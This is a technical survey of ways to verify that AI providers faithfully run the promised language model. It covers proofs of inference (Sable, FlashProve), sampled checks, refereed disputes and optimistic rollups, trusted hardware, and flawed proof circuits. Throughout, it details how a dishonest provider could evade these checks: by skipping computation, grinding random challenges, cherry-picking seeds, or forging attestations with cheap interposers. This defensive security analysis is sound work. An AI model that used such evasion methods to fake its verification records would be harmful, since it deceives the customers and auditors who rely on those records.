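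Parties other than the provider can also deceive the customer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) considers routing services that secretly pass requests to a cheaper model, and attackers who alter the reply on its way to the customer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* mentions "fairwashing", in which a company deceives an inspector by using an unbiased model during an audit and a biased one for its users.

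To detect any of this, the verifier needs a fixed record of what the provider promised, so the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Each later proof refers to that commitment. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published file. If they are secret, the customer learns only that the same weights produced every reply. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that a commitment binds the provider to particular weights, not to a marketing name.

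The claim *y* = *p*(*x*) becomes *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *W* is the weights, *x* is the prompt and *r* is the random seed the model uses to pick each token. In Solberg's system Sable, the seed depends on a fresh random number that the customer sends with each request, so the server cannot simply choose a convenient seed.

### Why a neural network is hard to prove

Succinct proofs use exact equations between whole numbers. Language models use *floating-point* numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Graphics cards add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests they are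 handling, so the same model can give slightly different results for the same prompt. If the difference changes one token, the rest of the reply can change too.

Developers avoid this problem by proving a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and specifies every rounding step. In Sable, for example, the weights are whole numbers between −127 and 127.

Whole numbers create a separate problem because the proof works modulo a prime. Sable's prime is a little under 2<sup>31</sup>, which makes the arithmetic fast, but a sum of 32,768 products of these small numbers can reach a quarter of that prime. If a sum could exceed the prime, a dishonest prover could replace it with a different number that has the same remainder, just as 100 and 3 are equal modulo 97. Solberg therefore had to show that neither side of any equation in the system can grow large enough for this to happen.

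Between the matrix multiplications, a model applies functions such as exponentials, which can't be expressed simply as additions and multiplications. The prover usually handles these by showing that each input-output pair it used appears in a published table. A run of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion of these lookups. Sable's method checks them by counting how often each pair occurs, modulo the prime 2,130,706,433, so a false pair that occurred exactly that many times would count as zero. Solberg prevents this by splitting the lookups into batches of about a billion, each too small to contain that many copies.

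The trace of the same run has about 600 billion numbers, too many to fit in the memory of the graphics card or its host computer, so Sable processes the model one layer at a time and recomputes intermediate results when it needs them again. Lim and Yong had a similar problem with the weights of Llama-2-70B. Keeping the weights in memory both as integers and as finite field elements would have taken 2.8 TB, so they moved the integers to disk and processed the weights in batches.

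### Proving every step

In 2024 a system called zkLLM proved runs of models with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes each, according to Solberg. In *zkGPT* the following year, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved a run of GPT-2, which is about a hundredth the size of the largest of those models, in 22 seconds without a graphics card. *NANOZK* produces a separate constant-size proof for each layer. But in February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, still called full proofs infeasible for large models.

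Two systems changed this later in the year. One was Sable. The other was FlashProve, which Anthropic published in November and which proves runs of Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters. Llama 4 is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so a token uses about 16 billion of the parameters. Solberg compares the three systems by the time they take per token and per parameter used:

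| System | Model | Tokens | Graphics card | Proving time | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMa-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 | 24 prompts of 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 0.75 |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 6.27 |

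By this measure, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM on Qwen2.5-32B. Part of the gain comes from running Sable on a newer card with 3.5 times as many cores, and part may come from zkLLM hiding the weights, which Sable does not do.

Producing Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on Solberg's own software, or about 90 times as long as running it on standard, faster software. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve, so the two systems have similar overhead. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public prices for renting the card.

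Sable and FlashProve prove different things. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of each token and the rule for when to stop. Without the stopping rule, the beginning of any valid reply would also be valid, and the server could cut replies short to save work. By default, FlashProve proves a single token, the one its version of the model ranks as most likely after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random choices, and it accepts a reply that was cut short as a valid shorter reply.

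FlashProve keeps the weights secret, which a company with a proprietary model needs, but Sable's proofs gradually reveal them. Each proof discloses the encoded weights at a few hundred random places in every block, and anyone who has half of an encoded block can work out the rest. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

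Checking the proofs is slower than on a blockchain. Sable's verifier takes 19 seconds on one processor core for a 4,096-token request, and the proof is 135 MiB long. The original run took under two seconds on a graphics card, but the verifier needs neither the card nor the weights. For FlashProve, Merbaum and colleagues cite about 59 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt and 21 seconds to check it. In their own system, Maverick, the server only runs the model, and the customer stores 3.3 GB of tables instead of Llama 4's 400 GB of weights. This takes far fewer resources when a customer wants to check replies as they arrive, but a proof can be passed on to an auditor or a court, who can check it years later.

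### The cost of changing the model

A full proof covers the whole-number version of a model, which behaves a little differently from the original. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B rank a different token first at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. On MMLU, the whole-number version scores 1.4 percentage points lower than the original. Solberg also found that rounding certain numbers to 8 bits causes about a third of the difference in how well the two versions predict text. Using 12 bits instead would make proofs take an estimated 30% to 68% longer.

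Song objects to the whole approach because the proof covers a different version of the model from the one providers run. If a provider serves the original model and proves the other version, the two will sometimes output different tokens, and then an honest provider cannot produce a proof. Song adds that these failures depend on the model's hidden internal numbers, so each failure leaks a little information about them.

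Solberg proposes that the provider serve the whole-number version. On a single request, that version generated 27.5 tokens a second, slightly more than a standard 8-bit version of the model. With 32 requests at once, it ran at 79% of the standard version's speed. Serving this version removes the disagreement, but the provider has to replace its production software and accept a slightly worse model. A provider might agree to that if its customers demand proofs, but probably not if it competes mainly on quality and price.

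### Checking a random sample

In a sampling system, the server records its intermediate results, such as the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and commits to all of them. The verifier reveals which steps it will check only after the server has committed. If a fraction *f* of the steps are wrong, one random check misses them with probability 1 − *f*. All of *k* independent checks miss them with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

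| Steps altered | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One in a hundred | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

If only one of a million steps is wrong, the verifier would have to check 950,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is nearly as much work as checking them all.

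A succinct proof catches even a single wrong step, because its error-correcting code spreads the error through the whole trace. Lim and Yong note that their sampling system has no such encoding, so one wrong step stays in one place. One may be enough for a dishonest server, which can alter a single step, compute everything after it honestly, and arrive at a different answer.

### Sampled proofs up to 70 billion parameters

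Lim and Yong's system, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, divides a run into chunks and produces a succinct proof for each chunk in a sample. The sample always includes the chunks that touch the prompt and the reply, so that the server cannot present the record of some other conversation. A run of Llama-2-70B has 163 chunks. The prototype proved the two required chunks and three random ones in 21 minutes, on a computer with 2 TB of memory and no graphics card, and checking the proofs took 46 seconds. If exactly one of the other 161 chunks is wrong, three random chunks have a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of including it. Sampling twenty random chunks would raise the chance to 12%. If eight chunks were wrong, a sample of twenty would catch at least one of them 66% of the time.

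The savings are clearest on the smaller model TinyLlama, where proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all 47. Most of the proving work depends on the model's weights rather than the length of the text, so Lim and Yong also combined twelve requests into one proof. Twelve separate proofs took 6.5 times as long. But the combined requests share one sample, so cheating in all twelve can go undetected if the sample happens to miss it.

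Lim and Yong assume that the server may invent intermediate results, skip work or lower the precision, but that it cannot predict or influence which chunks the verifier will pick. The Fiat–Shamir transform does not guarantee this, because the server can keep making false records until the hash selects chunks that don't reveal the cheating. On GPT-2, Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. At that speed, a server facing a 95% chance of detection would need about twenty attempts, or a quarter of a second. They therefore require an outside service to record exactly one commitment per request and then supply a random number. Their prototype does not include this service.

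Song's FlashProve-Next instead makes the chance that cheating goes undetected so small that retrying does not help. It draws 105 random checks from each of three pools. If at least half of a pool is bad, all 105 checks miss it with probability at most 2<sup>−105</sup>, which meets Song's limit on the chance that a provider ever succeeds. The guarantee does not cover pools that are less than half bad, and Song states that, at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Lowering the threshold from one half to 10% takes 691 checks per pool and about 6.6 times as much proving.

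The separate pools prevent a provider from reading the prompt with the real model and writing the whole reply with a cheaper one. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500, generating the reply accounts for only about 5% of the computation, so a provider who cheated this way could stay far below the threshold if there were a single pool.

FlashProve-Next also lets the provider run its usual floating-point software instead of the whole-number version of the model. The proof shows that each sampled step is right to within the rounding error the hardware can cause. Each check starts from the numbers the server recorded, so these errors do not build up from layer to layer. In Song's tests, none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix multiplication failed the check.

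Allowing for rounding lets a provider cheat by skipping work that changes the result by less than the rounding error. For example, the provider can ignore earlier words that have almost no attention weight in the model. Song estimated from tests on Qwen3-4B that a provider could save at most 12% to 15% of the computation this way on texts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34% to 55% on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Additional checks reduced these figures by a third to a half.

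The prototype is also slow. It took 450 seconds to prove a response from Qwen3-0.6B, even with about half the usual number of checks. Sable proves every step of a model fifty times larger in a quarter of that time. So far, the main benefit of Song's design is that providers can keep their software and their secrets, and sampling has not yet produced any savings.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

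*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) drops the proof of each sampled step. The server commits to the model's intermediate results, and the verifier asks to see some of them, mainly from the layers that most affect the output. For LLaMA2, this took the server an extra 0.97% of the model's run time and the verifier 0.12%. The method was up to 48% more robust against attacks designed to evade it than the best earlier method, which requires the verifier to have a graphics card.

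The system allows for a server that returns any false output, but it needs a trusted party to carry out the setup. The cryptography guarantees only that the server cannot change a number after committing to it. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish where the number came from. The verifier catches a wrong output with a probability that depends on which layers it chooses.

The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* cuts the server's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. The server commits to the value of every *neuron*, one of the small units that make up a neural network. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer and recomputes its value from the correct weights and the committed values of its inputs, which are neurons in the layer before. Then it picks one of those inputs at random and checks it the same way, continuing back to the prompt.

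Checking isolated neurons is simpler but worked poorly in the experiments, because a false record usually differed from a true one only in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would find nothing wrong. A path from the output to the prompt passes through every layer, and the server cannot fake the prompt because the customer supplied it.

The protocol has a formal guarantee only against a server that runs a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised one. The guarantee probably does not cover a copy of the right model retrained to behave differently on a few rare prompts. There is only experimental evidence that the protocol catches a server that fabricates its record in some cleverer way. The researchers tried several natural strategies on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B. None escaped detection, and they conjecture that others would fail too. Relying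 on experiments gives up some of what makes verifiable computation attractive, because the designers have to anticipate how a server might cheat. The server also reveals some of the model's internal values.

These weaknesses matter less when the motive is money. A provider saves very little by cheating on one request, so it has to cheat on many, and it risks getting caught each time. Lim and Yong calculate that if one audit has only a 3/161 chance of catching a provider that always cheats, 37 independent audits have a 50% chance and 160 have a 95% chance. A large enough fine would make such cheating unprofitable.

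Sampling is less likely to catch a server that makes one small change to an important reply. Suppose the server replaces one token in a 500-token reply, perhaps a digit in a bank account number, and computes everything else correctly. FlashProve-Next's 105 checks on the reply's tokens would find the change about a fifth of the time, and the server could try again. Sable would reject the altered reply because its proof covers every token. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a provider that cuts costs, but a customer who fears a single important change needs a full proof or a check like Maverick's.

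### What a valid proof leaves open about the answer

Even a full proof covers only the version of the model that the provider committed to, which may be a bad copy of the one the customer expected. In Lim and Yong's early experiments, a standard conversion tool stored some of TinyLlama's internal numbers with only 12 bits, and the model produced nonsense for which a server could still have provided a valid proof. Using about 24 bits fixed the problem, and the converted model then agreed with the original on the most likely next token about 85% of the time. Lim and Yong recommend that providers report this agreement separately, since no proof of inference measures it.

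A provider may also be able to choose among several honestly computed replies. Most services add randomness to their models, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Solberg notes that a server could refuse requests until the customer's random number gives a reply that suits the provider, and suggests that customers count refusals. Song's system does not protect against a provider that keeps drawing new random numbers of its own. If a model recommends a product in one reply out of ten, a provider that wants to sell that product would need about ten tries to get the recommendation with a valid proof attached.

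Hidden instructions are another gap. Sable requires the customer to see everything the model read, including any instructions the provider added. Many companies keep those instructions secret, and FlashProve-Next lets them do so by including them in the commitment. The customer can then be sure that the provider has not changed the instructions since publishing the commitment, but not that they serve the customer's interests.

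## Rival challengers and trusted hardware as cheaper substitutes for proof

A provider that proves every step of a language model's run does at least 40 times as much work as the run itself. Customers can get weaker evidence that the provider ran the model faithfully with much less work. They can hire two providers to do the same run and use a quick procedure to settle any disagreement, which takes three or four times as much work as a single run. Or the provider can use a chip that signs a record of the program it loaded, which adds a few percent to the work of the run.

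### Two servers and a referee

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how a weak client can get the right answer from several powerful servers as long as one of them is honest. A majority vote would need most of them to be honest. In this method, called *refereed delegation*, the client accepts the output if all the servers agree. If two servers disagree, the client works out which one is wrong without running the whole program.

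Suppose the program starts with 1 and doubles it eight times, and server B makes a mistake in step 6:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Server B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 65 | 130 | 260 |

The servers agree on the starting number but not on the result. The referee asks both for the number after step 4, halfway through. Both answer 16, so the disagreement must arise later. For step 6, server A answers 64 and server B answers 65, so it arises at step 5 or 6. For step 5, both answer 32, so it arises at step 6. The referee doubles 32 itself, gets 64, and finds that server B is wrong.

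This search is called *bisection* because each question halves the disputed part of the run. A run of 2<sup>40</sup> steps, about 1.1 trillion, takes 40 rounds of questions. A processor that executes a billion steps a second would need about 18 minutes to repeat the run, but the referee executes only one step.

The state of a real program includes all its memory, which may be many gigabytes, so the servers send hashes instead. At 32 bytes per hash, two servers send about 2.5 KB over 40 rounds. To run the last step, the referee needs only the part of memory that the step uses. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), a server supplies a list of what the step reads and writes, along with hashes that tie those values to the state both servers accepted.

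A dishonest server can also lie about the intermediate states, but this only changes which false step the referee checks. Throughout the search, the servers agree on the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on its end. The honest server always gives the true state, so the agreed start is true and the other server's version of the end is false.

The guarantee fails if all the servers give the same wrong answer, because the referee then has no disagreement to settle. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak verifier with competing provers, one of them honest, to work by Feige and colleagues in the 1980s, and notes that the idea resembles debate between AI systems.

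### How optimistic rollups use disputes

On a blockchain, the referee can be a program that anyone can call. *SafeComp* (2020) credits the TrueBit project with the first protocol of this kind. The rollups Arbitrum and Optimism later adopted this approach. They are called *optimistic* because they accept a result unless somebody objects.

The operator of an optimistic rollup runs a batch of transactions and posts the resulting balances to Ethereum with a deposit but no proof. The transactions are public, so anyone can rerun them. Anyone who gets a different result can put down their own deposit and start a dispute during a *challenge window*. The program on Ethereum then conducts the bisection and runs the last step. The loser forfeits its deposit. If nobody objects before the window closes, the result becomes final and users can withdraw money based on it.

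Both sides must also answer within a time limit. In the dispute protocol *Dave* (2024), a match between two claims ends when the referee checks a step or when one side's time runs out. The limit prevents a cheat from avoiding a loss by never answering, but it also means that an honest challenger who goes offline can lose.

Withdrawals from Optimism take about a week, and Arbitrum's challenge window is nearly as long. Challengers need time to rerun the transactions and to get their moves onto Ethereum even if an attacker pays to crowd them out. A rollup that posts succinct proofs can release money as soon as a program on Ethereum has checked them.

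An optimistic rollup is therefore safe only if at least one honest challenger has enough money and watches throughout the window. The deposits required can be large. On Optimism, an attacker needs to deposit about 300 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to take a dispute to its last step, according to *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities*. An honest opponent also has to post deposits for its own moves, and gets them back only at the end.

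An attacker can also post many false results at once. If an honest challenger had to defeat 1,000 of them one at a time, at a week each, it would take 19 years. A knockout tournament would take about ten rounds. Arbitrum, which had allowed only approved parties to take part in disputes, opened them to everyone in February 2025 with a protocol called BoLD (bounded liquidity delay). Each claim in BoLD commits to the whole history of the run, so all honest participants make the same claim and any of them can defend it against every rival at once. This puts a fixed limit on how long an attacker can delay withdrawals. Trail of Bits (2024), a security company, audited fixes to BoLD and found three problems, none rated above "low".

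### The verifier's dilemma

A challenger has to rerun every batch but earns money only when it finds a false result. Suppose rerunning a batch costs $1, and catching a false result earns $10,000 from the cheat's deposit. Checking is profitable only if more than one result in 10,000 is false. But if challengers check everything, cheats always lose their deposits, so nobody cheats and the challengers earn nothing. Some of them stop checking, and cheating eventually becomes profitable again. Adding more challengers doesn't solve this problem, known as the *verifier's dilemma*, because each can leave the work to the others.

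TrueBit's remedy is to make the operator post a wrong result at random times and to pay a jackpot to whoever reports it. Challengers cannot recognise these forced errors without redoing the computation. If one result in a thousand is a forced error and the jackpot is $2,000, a lone challenger earns $2 per check on average even if nobody cheats, though somebody has to fund the jackpots.

The servers might also avoid the work by agreeing on an invented answer. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) describes a scheme in which two servers commit to their answers privately, and a server that breaks such an agreement and reports the correct answer earns a large reward. This gives each server a reason to betray the other, but the scheme would not work if one company secretly ran both.

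In practice, optimistic rollups probably depend mostly on businesses that check results for their own protection. An exchange that credits customers with money from a rollup could lose that money if it accepted a false result, so it has a reason to rerun the transactions even if nobody pays it to.

### Optimism's dispute system in 2024

In June 2024, Optimism began letting anyone post results and start disputes. Two months later, the Optimism Foundation went back to permissioned operation, as The Block reported in *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024). Three groups of auditors had found flaws in the system after its launch. Code4rena's *Optimism Superchain* (2024) alone lists 16 distinct vulnerabilities, which 34 contributors found in two weeks.

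Mofi, in *Upgrade Proposal #10*, described the twelve most important flaws for OP Labs, the company that develops the software. Mofi rated two as high in severity, three as medium and seven as low. They included the following:

- A program could request memory in a way that gave it access to everything in the simulated computer, including the code being run.
- An attacker could defeat a true claim about block 13 with a valid run that continued to block 14.
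- An attacker could supply too little gas for an operation and so replace a correct value with an error message, which would give the wrong side the win.
- An honest challenger could run out of time and lose its deposit, even though the dispute as a whole came out right.
- One instruction of the simulated processor did not follow the processor's specification.

A comment on *Upgrade Proposal #10* pointed out that the auditors had rated the memory flaw critical. OP Labs rated it lower because it believed other protections made an attack infeasible.

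Several of these flaws were in the code that runs the disputed step. Bisection reduces the referee's work to a single step, but if the referee runs that step differently from the honest participant, the honest participant can lose despite making no mistakes.

Nobody exploited the flaws. Mofi also states that users' money was never at risk, because the foundation could cancel a suspicious dispute or switch to a fallback in which only OP Labs posts results. The foundation chose the fallback, which invalidated all pending withdrawals. A user who had requested a withdrawal six days before the repair would wait 13 days in total. OP Labs scheduled the repair for 11 September 2024 and reviewed the changes internally, without another outside audit. Its policy did not require audits of the dispute programs, because OP Labs considered any bug in them easy to recover from with the fallback.

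In the discussion of the proposal, one participant objected that if the system is often in fallback, its safety depends mostly on the honesty of the Security Council, a committee with emergency powers, and that this defeats the purpose of open disputes. This seems right for the weeks in question, when the council kept the money safe and the dispute protocol added little.

The later notice *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes a different problem: some operations could run on the rollup but were too large for Ethereum to repeat, so an honest participant might have been unable to prove its case. One of the two flaws, which affected only test networks, arose because Ethereum introduced a limit on transaction size. Again, nobody exploited either flaw. The notice explains that Optimism's designers assume the dispute system has bugs and rely on monitoring, delays and the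 power to cancel disputes.

Optimism's notices report that no exploits occurred, but they don't give the number of disputes. According to a reply below Mofi's proposal, results are posted about once an hour, or nearly 9,000 times a year. Even if disputes were known to be rare, it would be hard to tell whether deposits deter cheats or few people are checking.

### Disputes over machine learning

Refereed delegation assumes that honest servers always get identical results. Different graphics cards break this assumption because they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so a referee might rule against an honest server for using a different card.

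*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of additions. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms. RepOps lets the card compute different entries at the same time but adds the terms of each entry in a set order. This leaves part of the card idle, and the table shows how much longer RepOps took than standard software.

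| Model | Graphics card | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-1B | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The library works only with 32-bit numbers and one card per server. Commercial providers usually use shorter numbers, which are faster to compute with, and spread large models over several cards. The overhead compared with their normal service would therefore be higher than the figures in the table.

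opML, which settles disputes about a model's output on a blockchain, makes results reproducible by using integer arithmetic and performing any floating-point operations in software. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh calculate with 64-bit numbers, round the results to 32 bits and record which way they rounded the close cases, so that another server can round them the same way. Arun and colleagues report that this method slows training by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4, but produces 18 MB of records per training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also object that the method fails if a rounding error grows large enough to affect the 32-bit result.

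When two servers disagree about a training run, Verde first finds the training step where they diverged. Hashing an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds, which is too long to do after every step, so each server saves only, say, 20 checkpoints during the run. The referee finds the first checkpoint that differs, and the servers rerun only the part just before it, with 20 more closely spaced checkpoints. They continue until a single training step is left. The servers rerun 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + … of the training, or about 5%. With 100 checkpoints they would rerun about 1%, but storage would rise from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

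The referee then looks inside that training step for the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on which the servers' records differ. If one server used the wrong operation or the wrong input, the referee can tell from the model's description and the hashes. If the servers agree on the operation and its inputs but not on the output, the referee has to run the operation itself, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

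If every server is dishonest but they give different answers, Verde exposes all but one and accepts the remaining server's output. Customers therefore need servers that are unlikely to collude or fail together, which Arun and colleagues note might happen if they all used the same data centre.

In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing a succinct proof takes 10,000 or more times as much computation as running the program, compared with less than ten times for refereed delegation. Sable and FlashProve have since narrowed the gap. Verde's two servers each take 1.6 to 2 times as long as usual, so together they do three or four times the work of a plain run. On that basis, proving a model's run now takes perhaps 10 to 30 times as much computation as using Verde. Verde also covers training, which Sable and FlashProve do not.

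### What a chip's signature shows

With trusted hardware, the provider runs the model once, at nearly full speed, and the processor produces a signature as evidence. The program runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's operator should not be able to read or change it. Intel's TDX, which is replacing the older SGX, and AMD's SEV-SNP can each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

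When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads to produce the *launch measurement*. On request, it signs a report containing this measurement and details of the machine's state. The signing key comes from a secret inside the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the manufacturer certifies this key through a chain that leads back to the manufacturer's own key.

This procedure is *remote attestation*. The customer checks that the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, the signature is valid, the firmware is up to date, and the launch measurement matches the hash of the software the provider promised to run. The report should include a fresh random number from the customer so that the provider cannot reuse an old report.

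Most of a language model's work happens on a graphics card, so the card needs protection too. Nvidia's recent cards have a confidential mode and can produce their own signed reports. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of such machines, combines the card's evidence with the processor's in one report. The launch measurement covers only the software loaded at the start, so that software has to check any model weights it loads later.

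*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares protected and unprotected runs on the same machine with eight Nvidia B200 cards. Protection slowed a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5% on four cards and 3% on eight. Training on eight cards slowed by 10% to 13%, because the cards had to encrypt everything they sent each other.

These figures are for carefully configured software. Standard setups lost 30% to 40%, mostly because each instruction the processor sends to the card takes about 12 microseconds longer when encrypted. Sending many instructions as a single package removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, it cut the time per token from 2.41 times the unprotected time to 1.04 times. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

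### Forged attestations

Since September 2025, researchers have published several attacks on that security. Most use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported a separate attack that extracted an SGX signing key. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed how to make a processor read old data as if it were new. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access.

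| Attack | Made public | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | October 2025 | under $1,000 | An SGX signing key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | under $1,000 | Signing keys from fully updated Intel machines, and false reports that pass every check |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | A false launch measurement in a valid Intel TDX report |
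| Mior | September 2026 | none | Valid AMD SEV-SNP reports for machines under the attacker's control |

Before TEE.fail, researchers had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts and tools that a hobbyist might own. With a stolen Intel key, they could sign any report. They also passed off a report from an Nvidia card in a different computer as their own, and ran an unprotected language model service that still passed attestation.

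A false report of this kind is much worse than a proof's small soundness error. A cheating prover with a 2<sup>−100</sup> chance of success will almost certainly never succeed, but someone who has extracted a signing key can sign unlimited false reports about any program. Someone who kept the secret from a trusted setup could likewise forge as many proofs as they liked.

Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its products' protections. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a software update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory.

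So the manufacturers had not promised to prevent these attacks, but many customers want protection from the machine's operator, who has physical access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that customers must trust the cloud company as well as the chip's maker. For someone who suspects an AI provider of substituting a cheaper model, attestation is therefore most useful when the provider rents its machines from a separate cloud company with no reason to help it cheat, and least useful when the provider owns the data centre.

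Mior is harder to dismiss, because trusted hardware is supposed to withstand an operator who controls the software. Other recent attacks affect privacy more than faithful execution. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that the operator of an Intel TDX machine can reconstruct users' prompts by observing which parts of memory the processor uses as it splits the text into tokens. This attack does not let the operator fake the answers.

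The way customers connect to attested machines also has a weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes an attack, studied by researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a customer checks a genuine server but sends data to a different, compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

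Some operators now try to establish where a machine is as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues describe services that check whether a processor is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation, as well as the manufacturer, endorse the machine. These measures would make it harder to use a key stolen from a machine in someone's home, but they offer little protection if the organisation running the approved data centre cheats.

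## Incomplete rules and the Zcash Orchard flaw

A succinct proof shows that some trace satisfies every equation in a circuit, but not that the equations describe the program the developer intended. If the developer leaves out an equation, a false claim may satisfy all the others, and a dishonest prover can then produce a valid proof of it. A circuit with this fault is *under-constrained*. More bits of security would not help, because the fault is in the equations and not in the cryptography. The cryptocurrency Zcash had such a circuit for four years, in the system that came to hold most of its users' private money.

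### Proving that a number is not zero

Most programming languages can test whether a number *X* is zero in one line. A circuit has only addition and multiplication in a finite field, so it has no such test. Chaliasos and colleagues describe two substitutes. In a field with *p* elements, *X*<sup>*p*−1</sup> equals 1 for every *X* except 0, so the circuit could compute that power. In a field of about 2<sup>256</sup> elements, this would take several hundred multiplications. The circuit needs fewer multiplications if the prover supplies a *hint*, a number *H* that should equal 1/*X*. The circuit then needs only one equation, *X* · *H* = 1.

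Modulo 97, if *X* is 5, the prover supplies 39, because 5 × 39 is 195, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. If *X* is 0, no hint works, because *X* · *H* is 0 whatever the prover supplies.

Now suppose the developer writes the code that computes *H* but forgets the equation. The prover's software still writes 39 into the trace when *X* is 5, and everything seems to work. But a dishonest prover can use different software that sets *X* to 0 and *H* to any number, and the verifier will accept the proof.

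How much this matters depends on what the rest of the circuit does with *X*. For example, a circuit can divide *a* by *b* by having the prover supply the quotient *q*, then checking that *q* · *b* = *a*. If *a* and *b* are both 0, every *q* passes, so the prover can choose the result of the division unless the circuit has a working check that *b* is not 0.

An equation can also be too weak. Chaliasos and colleagues describe a circuit that takes the square root of *X* by having the prover supply a number *s* and checking that *s*² = *X*. Modulo 97, both 6 and 91 square to 36, so the prover can choose either output unless another equation specifies which root is correct.

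Developers use hints widely because they save so much proving time. Each hint needs an equation that has no counterpart in the original program, so developers can easily forget to add it.

### 141 reported vulnerabilities

Chaliasos and colleagues reviewed 107 audit reports on systems that use succinct proofs and collected the critical and high-impact flaws. Only 75 of the reports contained flaws specific to such proofs. Of the 141 vulnerabilities in the study, 101 came from these audits, 16 from public disclosures, and 24 from the bug trackers of popular projects. The researchers classified each vulnerability by the layer of the system that contained the mistake and by the property it broke.

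| Layer | Vulnerabilities | Broke soundness | Broke completeness | Broke zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit (the equations a developer specifies) | 99 (70%) | 94 | 5 | 0 |
| Backend (the prover and verifier software) | 23 (16%) | 17 | 3 | 3 |
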